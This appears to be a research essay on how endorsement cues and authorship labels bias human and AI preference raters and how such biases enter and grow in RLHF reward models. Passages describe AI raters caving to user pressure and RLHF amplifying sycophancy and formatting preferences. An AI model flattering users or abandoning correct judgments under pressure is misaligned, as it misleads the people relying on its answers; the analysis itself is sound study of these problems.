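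The evidence that the task matters is better, because Marioriyad and colleagues varied the texts while keeping the models and labels the same. GPT-4o, Qwen3, Llama 3 and both versions of Gemini all shifted more towards the human label on stories than on factual answers, although the difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash was one point. The researchers who ran the six-model experiment suggest that models rely more on superficial cues when quality is a matter of taste.

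Their own results for dates only partly fit that explanation. Models favoured texts labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled as written in 1950, but five of the six shifted more on factual answers than on stories. GPT-4o shifted by 30 points on factual answers and 16 on stories, and Llama 3 by 37 and 14. Claude 3 Haiku was the exception, shifting by 71 points on stories, more than any model did on factual answers. A label may instead have more effect where it seems relevant. The date of a scientific explanation can affect whether it is correct, and human experience may seem to matter more in fiction than in fact. Neither is very relevant to whether a comment contains a fallacy, which would fit Nahar and colleagues' results.

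The effect of format is harder to assess because none of these experiments varied it alone. In the paired tasks, each model saw two contrasting labels, and a slight leaning could decide a close choice. Nahar and colleagues gave one label to the whole set of comments and asked for separate ratings, where a slight leaning changes little. As they point out, though, *Label Effects* found that source labels influence models' trust ratings, so rating texts one at a time doesn't always remove the effect.

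A rough calculation suggests that rating comments one at a time could hide much of the bias that would appear in paired comparisons. The standard errors in Nahar and colleagues' results imply that a model's ratings of sound comments typically varied by about 0.9 points from one comment to another. With the basic prompt, the average difference between the human and AI labels on these comments was 0.27 points. If ratings follow a bell curve and the same difference held in pairs, a model comparing two sound comments would choose the one labeled human about 58% of the time. Swapping the labels would then shift its choices by about 16 percentage points, as much as GPT-4o shifted on stories. The studies may therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Presenting the news comments in pairs with contrasting labels, and the Queneau texts one at a time, would show how much the format matters.

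### Where the preference could come from

Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned to favour human labels partly from human preference data. In their view, RLHF trains a model to treat human judgment as the standard, and the model then defers to humans more generally. If they are right, AI raters could carry a bias from earlier human preference data into new datasets.

They don't explain how preference data would teach a model to favour text labelled "human" over text labelled "AI". The data normally records which answer won without labelling who wrote each one, so a model trained on it would see few examples of "human" text beating "AI" text. It might still learn the preference indirectly, for example if raters reward answers that play down what AI can do or refer people to a human expert.

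There are at least two other possible origins. Haverals and Martin mention that "AI" may often appear next to criticism in the text models learn from. A model trained to follow instructions may also treat any statement in its prompt as something the user wants it to consider, much as Mechanical Turk workers may have done with the labels they saw. This second origin would help explain why dates and education also have an effect, but not why gender doesn't, unless developers have specifically trained models to ignore it.

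In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) show that models favour some sources over others even when none is an AI. They gave 13 models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, place or organisation and asked which was correct. All 13 favoured a fact with a named source over one with no source available, and 11 favoured government bodies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. A general habit of deferring to humans over AI wouldn't produce this ranking. Models could learn it from ordinary text, since people often write about which sources they trust.

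All of these models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show which stage of training produced the ranking. Haverals and Martin also tested finished models, and Marioriyad and colleagues leave the role of training to future work.

A more direct test would compare one model at successive stages of training: the base model that has only learned to predict text, the version trained on example answers, and the version trained on preferences. Each would judge the same pairs twice, with the labels swapped the second time. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so researchers would need to compare the probabilities the model gives to the answers "A" and "B", as Schuster and colleagues did. If the base model's judgments shifted as much as the final model's, preference training would not be the source of the shift.

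If the shift grew only in the last stage, preference training would be responsible, but the people who supplied the preferences might not be. Researchers could test their role by training two copies of the same model, one on human preferences and one on automatic correctness checks, and seeing whether only the first came to favour the human label.

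## When following a human endorsement is reasonable

People and language models both tend to favour text that carries a sign of human authorship or approval, but this isn't necessarily a mistake. A competent reviewer's approval is evidence that an answer is good, so a rater trying to pick the better answer should take it into account. A junior doctor who gave no weight to a consultant's opinion would be a worse doctor for it. On this view, it is wrong to call deference a bias just because the endorsement influenced the rater.

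This objection is often correct for a single rater, but problems arise when a developer treats the labels of several such raters as separate opinions.

### An approval that every rater should follow

Suppose that one of the two rental-deposit answers is better, and that a reviewer who reads both picks it 80% of the time. Three raters then compare the same answers, and each sees the reviewer's choice but not the other raters'. Working alone, each rater would be right 70% of the time. Everyone's errors are independent.

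Suppose a rater prefers answer A but sees that the reviewer approved B. The chance that the reviewer is right and the rater wrong is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. The chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. When they disagree, B is therefore the better answer with probability 24/38, or 63%, so the rater should choose B. A rater who already preferred B has even more reason to choose it. All three raters therefore choose B whatever they thought of the answers, and each raises their accuracy from 70% to 80%.

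Their unanimous label is also right 80% of the time because it repeats the reviewer's choice, so the developer learns nothing from the three additional readings it paid for.

| How the developer arrives at a label | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|
| Majority of three blind votes, ignoring the reviewer | 78.4% |
| Three raters who all follow the reviewer | 80.0% |
| Three blind votes combined optimally with the reviewer's | 84.7% |

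The last row uses a rule that Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace to Nitzan and Paroush. The rule weights each vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right. The reviewer's vote has a weight of 1.39 and each rater's has a weight of 0.85, so the raters overrule the reviewer only when all three vote the other way. This happens with about 9% of pairs, and the raters are right on about three-quarters of them, which accounts for the whole gain over following the reviewer alone.

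Blind votes alone do slightly worse than deference because they leave out the best-informed person. The developer does best by hiding the reviewer's approval from the raters, then adding it back as one separate vote. Three deferential labels would count the reviewer's opinion three times. According to *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, simple averages have the same problem, since they give too much weight to information the judges share and too little to what each judge knows privately.

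The gain depends on the reviewer and the raters making independent errors. If a confident tone misleads both, the blind votes will add less than 4.7 points.

### Raters who know when they are sure

The example also assumes that raters are equally reliable on every pair, which makes deference look worse than it is. Suppose each rater is sure about half of the pairs and gets 90% of those right, but can only guess at the rest. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but they should follow the reviewer when they are guessing and overrule the reviewer when they are sure.

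Raters who do this are each right 85% of the time, and their majority is right 87.9% of the time. That is higher than the 84.7% in the table because these raters take into account how sure they are, which a blind vote for A or B doesn't record. If blind raters also reported whether they were sure, optimally combining their responses with the reviewer's vote would give the right answer 91.7% of the time. Blind rating therefore makes most sense when raters record their confidence, as they did on the nine-point scale that Stiennon and colleagues used. Without such a scale, showing raters the approval could produce better labels.

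Raters who see an endorsement need to judge well when to overrule the reviewer, and the evidence on whether they can is discouraging. Someone who uses another person's opinion rationally should be at least as accurate, on average, as someone who never sees it. But workers in Eickhoff's study became less accurate when they could see earlier votes. In breast screening, second readers agreed with the first reader's recalls more often when they could see them, but they didn't detect more cancers.

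### When an approval is weak evidence

The reviewer in the example compared both answers, but a badge saying "approved by a reviewer" may only mean that somebody looked at one answer and let it through. Suppose a reviewer who passes 90% of good answers and 60% of bad ones checked only answer B and approved it. The badge multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. If a rater who is right 70% of the time prefers A, that judgment multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. This outweighs the badge, so the rater should stick with A. Readers who gave chatbot advice little extra credit for a doctor's review may have reasoned this way.

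Raters can also have a good reason to agree that is unrelated to quality. On X's Community Notes, users rate notes that other users write about misleading posts. In September 2022, X began tying the right to write notes to how often a user's ratings matched the final verdict on each note. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that raters with minority views then moved towards the majority. Among 1,202 users who were active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note fitted their outlook fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Elon Musk bought the company that October, so the new rule may not be the only cause.

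A rater who follows an endorsement to protect their job is also behaving sensibly. But the resulting label is a guess about what the auditor wants, so it helps the developer only if the auditor is right.

### How many raters a correlated group is worth

Raters who follow the same approval make the same mistakes. A standard formula converts a group of such raters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

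effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the raters always err together. The three raters who copied the reviewer have a ρ of 1, so they count as one. If ρ were 0.5, they would count as 1.5. The effective number of raters can't exceed 1/ρ, so with a ρ of 0.2, even a thousand raters count as fewer than five.

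Researchers have applied the formula to AI raters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI raters, built from five models with two prompts each, judge preference pairs with known answers. The raters' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent raters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models asked whether one sentence follows from another, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent raters. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent raters of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Kohli roughly estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

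None of these raters saw an endorsement cue. Their errors are already correlated because some items are hard for everyone, and models may also have learned similar habits in training. If a visible approval raised the correlation among ten raters further, from 0.1 to 0.3, the effective number of independent raters would fall from 5.3 to 2.7. Weighting the votes can't recover much of this loss. The established methods that Kohli tested closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved.

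Labels can be good even when the effective number of raters is low. In one of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, three leading models from different companies were equivalent to only 1.4 independent raters, but their majority was right 93% of the time. The ten raters built from smaller models were equivalent to 3.75, but their majority was right only 60% of the time, with ties counted as errors. Similarly, showing the approval to the raters who were sometimes sure would cut their effective number from 3 to about 1.8 but raise their majority's accuracy from 78.4% to 87.9%. The effective number is mainly a guide to how much more confident a developer should be when raters agree.

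### Information cascades

Raters can become more and more deferential if each one sees what all the earlier ones chose. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, describe a paper submitted to one journal after another. A referee who knows that one journal rejected it should lean towards rejection, and a referee who knows of two rejections should lean further. An informational cascade begins when it makes sense to follow earlier decisions regardless of one's own information.

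Suppose raters who are each right 70% of the time choose in turn, seeing the earlier choices but with no reviewer, and the first chooses A after reading both answers. If the second prefers B, the evidence is evenly balanced and the second may as well choose at random. If the second also chooses A, the third should choose A even if B looks better, because the first choice certainly reflects a rater's own reading and the second probably does. The fourth can work out that the third would have chosen A anyway, so the third choice adds no information. Everyone after that is in the same position and also chooses A. If the first two raters choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

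With these raters, a cascade has begun by the third rater 79% of the time. The chance that the line eventually settles on the better answer is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

where p is each rater's accuracy. For p = 0.7 this is about 75%. A line of a hundred raters would do no better, even though a majority of just three blind raters is right 78.4% of the time.

When the best-informed person goes first, the cascade starts immediately. If a reviewer who is right 71% of the time goes first, every rater who is right 70% of the time should rationally follow, and the label is right 71% of the time. Without the reviewer, the same raters would have reached 75%. A weak approval can therefore do harm even when everyone uses it sensibly, because it stops the raters from revealing their own judgments. Some courts guard against this. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse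 order of seniority, and US Navy courts follow a similar order, according to the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021).

Full cascades are probably rare in paid rating, where people usually see at most one earlier decision. Forum votes fit the cascade model more closely. Cascades also depend on people having only a few possible responses. If raters could move a slider to show how strongly they preferred A, someone with doubts could move it less far, and later raters would learn from that. Because a cascade reflects so few independent readings, a little new evidence can rightly overturn it. A specialist who read the answers alone may be more informative than fifty raters who agreed after seeing one another's choices.

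### Herding that averages out

Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2022), in *The Bandwagon Effect*, defend herding in a different way. They accept that people follow earlier ratings but argue that this doesn't bias the average. In their model, people say one after another whether they like an item, and *p* is the share who would like it if they knew nothing of anyone else's opinion. The chance that the *n*th rating is positive is

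λₙ·p + (1 − λₙ)·m

where m is the average of the earlier ratings and λₙ is the weight people give to their own view. The first person has no one to follow, so λ starts at 1. It can then fall as ratings accumulate, but never rise.

The first rating is right on average. The second is a blend of *p* and the first rating, so it is also right on average, and the same is true of every later rating. Some items get a first rating that is too high and others get one that is too low, but these errors balance out across many items.

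Herding does slow learning. Knyazev and Oosterhuis simulated an item that 40% of people would like. Without herding, the estimate was reliably within 5 percentage points of the truth after fewer than 300 ratings. With weak herding, where λ fell towards 0.6, this took more than 1,000. With strong herding, where λ fell towards 0.1, a million ratings weren't enough. If λ falls fast enough, the estimate never settles on the truth. After an unlucky start, an item's later ratings will on average be too low.

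The assumptions behind this result don't hold for an approval badge. Even the first rater sees the badge, it may not reflect what raters in general would think, and it only pushes them toward the endorsed answer. Suppose that 40% of raters would prefer answer A, but a badge on A gets a fifth of the weight in every choice. The share choosing A becomes 0.8 × 40% + 20%, or 52%, and collecting more labels won't lower it. Forum votes don't fit the model perfectly either, since fake up-votes on the news site had a lasting effect but fake down-votes didn't.

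Knyazev and Oosterhuis also consider the possibility that other people's opinions change what someone really likes, in which case a rating given under that influence isn't distorted. They warn that this view could discourage developers from correcting for herding. Whether a correction is needed depends on what the developer wants the ratings to measure.

### What the labels are for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters' judgments. Under "extension", raters apply the developer's own standards to cases the developer has no time to judge. Under "evidence", they help establish something independent of the developer, such as a fact or a community's opinion. Under "authority", they have a right to help decide how the system behaves because they represent the public. Coyne doesn't discuss endorsement cues, but the distinction shows when following one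 would be an error.

| What the labels are for | Example | Should a rater follow an approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the developer's standards | Whether the assistant should sound excited or neutral | Yes, if the approver knows the standards better |
| Establishing a fact | Whether a medication dose is correct | Yes, if the approver is more reliable and the approval counts only once |
| Measuring a community's opinion | Whether a phrase is offensive | No, if the rater's own reaction is the data |
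| Giving the public a say | Whether to take a stance on a political controversy | No, if the approval comes from the developer |

Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured labelers who agreed with them. For such a project, a researcher's approval comes close to defining the right answer, and a rater who ignored it would be making a mistake. But a pair that a researcher has already judged hardly needs another label, so raters are useful for the pairs that no researcher has seen.

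Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant fits the evidence model better. Its researchers mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Visible approvals would undermine that plan. Coyne thinks even the Slack channel where the team discussed hard cases with workers diluted the workers' own judgments, though it may have been necessary.

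An approver's competence matters much less when the aim is to measure opinion. Suppose that 60% of a community finds a phrase offensive and 40% doesn't. If an approver correctly identifies the majority view and every rater follows that endorsement, the data will show complete agreement instead of a 60/40 split.

Whether raters should follow an endorsement is more open to debate under the authority model, because voters are free to take advice and a representative might reasonably trust an expert. Advice from the developer is harder to defend. Coyne argues that choosing raters because they agree with the designers, or overriding them when they disagree, destroys the independence their authority depends on. A badge from the developer's own reviewer could also destroy that independence, but less visibly.

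A single comparison can involve several of these purposes. The better answer about a rental deposit has to get the law right, suit the company's style and make sense to a tenant. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments on such qualities, with raters and instructions suited to each. A rater could then follow a housing lawyer on the deadlines without also following the lawyer on clarity.

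## How cue-driven labels change a reward model

The reward model's input doesn't include the endorsements shown to raters, so some of an endorsement's influence on raters can end up in the model's scores for certain kinds of writing, whether or not the raters were right to follow it. The size of this effect depends on how strong the cue is and which outputs carry it.

### Adding the cue to the Bradley–Terry model

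One extra term in the Bradley–Terry formula represents the cue:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ(c(A) − c(B)))

Here c(A) is 1 if output A carries the cue and 0 if it doesn't, and γ is the cue weight. If both outputs carry the cue, or neither does, the new term is zero. If only A carries it, the log-odds of choosing A rise by γ. The reward model never receives c, so training has to fit r(A) − r(B) alone to choices that also depend on the cue term.

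Label-swap experiments give a direct estimate of γ. Suppose the label "human" counts as 1 and "AI" as 0, and *d* is the log-odds that raters prefer the human-written text without labels. The log-odds are then d + γ with true labels and d − γ with swapped labels, so γ is half the difference. In Zhu and colleagues' rephrasing task, the log-odds were 0.61 with true labels and −0.77 with swapped ones, which gives a γ of about 0.69, enough to double the odds of choosing a text.

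| Raters and task | Log-odds, true labels | Log-odds, swapped labels | Cue weight γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, rephrasing | 0.61 | −0.77 | 0.69 |
| Zhu and colleagues, summaries | 0.44 | −1.18 | 0.81 |
| Zhu and colleagues, persuasion | 0.56 | −0.77 | 0.67 |
| Haverals and Martin, people | 0.09 | −0.47 | 0.28 |
| Haverals and Martin, AI models | 0.86 | −0.58 | 0.72 |

Haverals and Martin's odds ratios imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.37 for people and 0.63 to 0.81 for models. All five estimates compare a human label with an AI label. When both answers come from AI, a badge on one of them could have a smaller effect. In the breast-screening data, seeing a colleague's decision to recall a patient moved second readers by only about 0.24.

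The model also predicts that the average of the two log-odds should equal *d*, which can be tested against the data. For rephrasing, it predicts that workers without labels will choose the human text 48.0% of the time, and they chose it 48.8% of the time. The fit is worse for summaries, where the model predicts 40.8% and the actual figure was 45.0%.

### Why pooled percentages mislead

These estimates come from percentages averaged over many pairs, and averaging distorts log-odds. Suppose γ is 0.69 for every pair, but the human text is much better in half of them (d = 2) and much worse in the rest (d = −2). With true labels, raters choose the human text 94% of the time when it is better and 21% when it is worse. The average is 57%, which has log-odds of 0.30, so an estimate based on it would miss more than half of the cue's weight.

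The rephrasing percentages don't show whether the labels affected all raters equally. They would look the same if a third of the workers always chose the text labelled "human" and everyone else ignored the labels. Both explanations predict the same result for evenly matched texts, but not for lopsided pairs. If only 5% of raters would choose a text without labels, a constant cue weight of 0.69 would raise its share to about 9%, whereas a third of raters always following the label would raise it to about 37%. Distinguishing them requires data on which text each rater chose in each pair, so 0.69 is best treated as a rough estimate of the effect on close comparisons.

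### How the badge gets into the scores

If the cue weight is modest, the reward model's score for an output *x* will be approximately

learned score = r(x) + γ·q(x)

where q(x) is the share of outputs resembling *x* that carried the cue in the training data. Outputs "resemble" each other here if the reward model can't distinguish them by their text. The formula means that a text gets credit for looking like the texts that had badges.

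This credit can be deserved. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of good answers and 60% of bad ones. Then *q* is 0.3 higher for good answers, and a γ of 0.69 improves the reward model by widening the gap between good and bad answers by about 0.2. If reviewers instead approve 90% of long answers and 60% of short ones, whatever their quality, the reward model learns a bonus of about 0.2 for length.

### A badge placed at random

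If the software randomly picks which answer in each pair gets a badge, every kind of text is equally likely to have one, so *q* is the same for all outputs and cancels out of every comparison.

Some noise remains. If 62% of raters would prefer answer A without a badge, a badge on A raises this to 76% and a badge on B lowers it to 45%, for an average of about 61%. A is still ahead, and the preferred answer in any other pair would be too, because the badge helps and harms each answer equally often. But the reward model learns a gap between the scores that is about a tenth smaller, and the developer needs roughly a quarter more labels to be as sure which answer is better.

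That assumes the badge only adds a bonus. If it also halves the attention raters give to the content, the 62% preference falls to about 55%. A random badge still doesn't favour any style of writing, but it can waste a lot of the money spent on labels.

### A label that follows human-written text

The problem is more serious when a developer mixes human-written answers into the comparisons and labels them truthfully. In the summary task, workers leaned towards the machine summaries when they saw no labels, but clearly preferred the human ones when they saw true labels. A reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of summary should therefore score machine summaries higher on average if trained on the unlabelled choices, but human summaries higher if trained on the labelled ones.

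The preference then remains in the reward model after the labels are gone. A chatbot writes all of its own answers, but reinforcement learning would still favour those that most resemble the human texts in the training data. Zhu and colleagues similarly warn that if raters favour content they believe is human, RLHF may train models to fit that expectation.

The human and AI texts differed in length, which a reward model could pick up. Workers could barely tell which summaries were human, but the human ones averaged 36 words and the AI ones 44. If the lengths are independent and normally distributed, guessing that the shorter summary is the human one would be right about 72% of the time. A reward model trained on labels that favor human authorship could therefore learn to reward brevity. In the persuasion task, the human texts were longer, averaging 256 words against 231, so the same preference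 for human authorship might teach a model to reward length.

Human style is sometimes much easier to recognise. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports the preferences of ten annotators across six datasets. They identified the human text almost perfectly among Chinese forum answers and student essays, and they generally preferred it in those datasets. When they were unsure, they tended to prefer the machine's text. The paper attributes this to a social or psychological bias towards writing by other people. However, the human texts in the easily recognised datasets may also have been better, or at least more different from the machine's, so the pattern is weak evidence of bias. It is better evidence that *q* can vary a lot with the text. If people can spot human writing in some datasets almost every time, a reward model trained on many examples probably can too.

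### A badge that settles close calls

A constant γ moves the log-odds equally for every pair. Real raters may instead ignore the badge when one answer is plainly better and use it when the answers are close. Suppose one answer is plainly better in 70% of pairs, and raters choose it 90% of the time. In the other 30%, the answers are close, and raters choose the better one 60% of the time. Overall, 81% of the labels are right.

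If a randomly placed badge decides every close pair, raters are right about half of these by luck, and overall accuracy falls to 78%. A developer who checked the labels against a trusted set might not worry about a three-point drop. But the labels for close pairs, which were the only source of information about fine distinctions, would no longer reflect quality. The reward model could still distinguish good answers from bad ones, but it would have little training signal for distinguishing good answers from slightly better ones. The second skill matters more as a chatbot improves, because fewer of its answers are plainly bad.

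If the badge appears more often on responses in a particular style, rather than at random, the reward model will learn from the close pairs to favor that style. In those pairs, raters would have no strong opinion about the content to outweigh the badge.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

The badge is an example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context: anything that affects the feedback but isn't part of the reward model's input. Other examples are who the rater is, what day it is and which instructions the rater received. They prove that ordinary preference learning combines judgments made in different hidden contexts by a voting rule, the Borda count. An output's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other outputs:

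BC(a) = average over all outputs b of P(a preferred to b)

The probability inside the average is itself an average over all the hidden contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. If the reward model can give each output any score and is trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, its scores rank outputs in the same order as their Borda counts.

This rule counts how often an output wins but ignores how much better it is. The researchers' example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. To add illustrative numbers, suppose that 20% of students gain 10 units of benefit from the information and 80% lose 1 unit by having to skip it. The average student gains 1.2 units, but answers that include the information lose four comparisons out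 of five, so the reward model learns to favor answers that omit it.

A badge can do the same to the answers about a rental deposit. Suppose the badged answer gives the wrong legal deadline. Three raters in ten notice and think it's terrible, while the other seven see little difference and follow the badge. The wrong answer wins 70% of its comparisons and gets the higher score. It would get the same score if the mistake were a misplaced comma, because a choice between two answers doesn't record how strongly the rater felt. More labels wouldn't fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

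They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the learned order matches the order of average benefits if hidden context affects all outputs independently and in the same random way. This is why a random badge does little harm beyond adding noise. The guarantee fails when the badge goes to some kinds of output more than others. Even averaging the raters' opinions would then leave the badge's bonus in the result, so a better voting rule wouldn't be enough.

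The theory has some support from real data. In Anthropic's public preference dataset, HH-RLHF, raters judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, the one trained on helpfulness in 52.4%, and the combined one in 25.1%. The combined model's training data didn't indicate which standard lay behind each label, so the model learned a compromise. Different instructions probably influence labels much more than a badge would, so these figures show the mechanism but not the size of a badge's effect.

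### Choices that raters don't recognise

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested the reliability of preference labels, starting with whether people point out when their choices have been swapped. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF and had to justify some of their choices. On four of the 20 trials, the justification page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants failed to point out the swap in 91% of the 200 swapped trials (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 pointed out none of the four.

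One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page swapped in the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. But in about a third of the trials, the reason people gave matched the response they had originally chosen, so they apparently remembered some of it, even though they didn't notice or report the swap.

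The 91% measures how poorly people monitor their choices, not how many labels are wrong. The page showed one response with nothing to compare it with, and an ordinary rating project would have stored the real choice before any swap. Still, the result suggests that many of these preferences are weak, and participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Badges should influence weak preferences most easily, and raters who can't recognise their own choices probably can't report that influence afterwards.

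Wu also tested 15 language models as raters. When a calm message misstated their choice, nine accepted the mistake at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six did so in 4% to 33% of trials. The models' resistance mostly vanished when the user expressed an opinion. When the user called the rejected response much better and suggested that the model reconsider, the median model switched in 91% of trials. This message is closer to an approval cue than the authorship labels in the earlier experiments on AI raters, but it also directly pressures the model to change its choice. A badge in the original prompt would exert much less pressure.

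### How many bad labels a reward model can absorb

Only the third experiment tested reward models. Wu reversed a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, then trained two kinds of reward model on the result: DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion. A separate set of 8,552 test pairs kept its original labels.

The main measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which a model scored the preferred response above the rejected one. This margin halved when an estimated 16.3% of the labels were wrong for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model ranks correctly, hardly changed at lower error rates. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels wrong and by 4.5 points with 30% wrong. It dropped to chance at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

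The Bradley–Terry model explains most of this. If 90% of raters prefer answer A, reversing 16.3% of the labels at random lowers A's share to 77% and its log-odds from 2.2 to 1.2, but A is still well ahead. Accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead, so it doesn't reflect the smaller margin. But the smaller margin still matters. With 10% of labels reversed, the reward model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the clean model, although some of these changes might appear between any two training runs. The models also relied more on length as more labels were reversed. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

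Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. Reversing the smallest-margin labels nearly destroyed the signal in both models, and DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from its clean version, almost as many as with pure noise (44%). Reversing the largest-margin labels left the signal largely intact, and DeBERTa ranked 23% of test pairs differently.

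This result supports the worry about badges that decide close pairs, but it exaggerates the likely harm because the experiment reversed every close label, which teaches the model the opposite of the truth. A random badge that decided every close pair would reverse only some of the labels. The result is also a little surprising, since reversing a clear preference should mislead a model more than reversing a marginal one. Perhaps the remaining data contradicts a reversed clear label strongly enough for training to override it, while less of the data is relevant to a close one.

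To test whether the damage would reach a chatbot's answers, Wu used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, the benefit of selection shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and it disappeared at 50%. The damaged reward models still gave higher and higher scores to the responses they picked from larger groups, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement. Wu judged the selected responses with the clean reward model, which gives that model's own selections the greatest possible advantage. No people rated the selected responses, and no chatbot went through reinforcement learning.

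A computer program produced all the wrong labels in these training experiments, so the thresholds don't carry over directly to labels from raters who have seen a cue. If 62% of raters would normally prefer the better of two answers, a randomly placed badge with a γ of 0.69 would change about 16% of their choices, which is close to the level that halved DeBERTa's margin. Reversing 16% of the labels at random would cut the 62% to 58%, but the badge cuts it only to 61%, because about half of the changes it causes favour the better answer. If the badge always sat on the worse answer, the same number of changed labels would cut the 62% to 45% and reverse the ranking. The harm therefore depends less on how many labels a cue changes than on whether the changes all favour the same kind of text.

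### Small biases that grow in training

A few changes can have a large effect if they all favour the same kind of text. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started with about 71,600 preference pairs that contained no lists. They then added pairs of responses that were identical except that one used a list, and marked the list as preferred. The reward model trained without these extra pairs scored the list version higher in 51% of tests. Adding pairs equal to 0.14% of the data, or about 100, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

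These extra pairs were unusually effective training data because every one favoured the list, nothing else in the pair could explain the choice, and the rest of the data had no lists to contradict them. A badge would only partly influence choices, in pairs that differ in dozens of ways. The experiment shows that a biased batch doesn't have to be large to affect a reward model, which matters if a developer adds a few hundred human-written reference answers with their source showing, but it doesn't show that 100 labels from swayed raters would have the same effect.

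Ordinary data contains weaker biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 response pairs from a dataset behind several leading open reward models. Annotators chose the response with a structured format, such as a list, in 65.5% of pairs where only one response had it, and the response with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one used it. The researchers then rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time and compared reward models' choices with people's. Across five features, including length, vagueness and flattery, having more of a feature correlated with being preferred at an average of +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

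Some of this gap could exist even if training did not exaggerate annotators' preferences. Reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs, far above 65.5%. But if the responses were otherwise identical, a model that had learned a 65.5% preference exactly would prefer the structured version every time, because that version would always score slightly higher and the test counts only which score is higher. People also liked structure in the rewritten pairs about as much as the models did. The results for jargon and vagueness are more convincing, because the models disagreed with the majority of people more than half of the time. But the study compares existing models with a sample of their training data, so it can't prove that the skewed labels caused the disagreement.

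The counting effect still matters in practice because later training also makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. When reinforcement learning includes a penalty for straying from the original model, the optimal result is to multiply that model's odds of producing each kind of output by e^(β × reward advantage), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a chatbot writes in a human-like style 10% of the time, and the reward model has learned to give that style a bonus of 0.69. The share rises to 18% if β is 1 and to 78% if β is 5, even though no rater's preference has changed.

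*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same process for flattery and agreement. In its analysis, reinforcement learning only enlarges a bias already in the learned reward, which acquires the bias if raters favour responses that affirm the user's view. Under gentle optimisation, agreement increases when agreeing responses score higher on average. Under strong optimisation, a few responses with extreme scores can determine whether agreement rises or falls, so a developer who checks only the average difference in score may predict the wrong outcome. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* only sketches a similar argument about raters' working conditions.

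Zhang and colleagues observed the growth directly when they used their biased reward models to train chatbots, which then wrote more lists and bold text than before. The increase was larger when the chatbot kept generating new responses for the reward model to score, and one round of this training on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO on 60,000. Even the reward model without the added pairs somewhat increased the use of both formats, so removing the obvious examples from the data hadn't made it neutral.

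### From the rater's screen to the reward model

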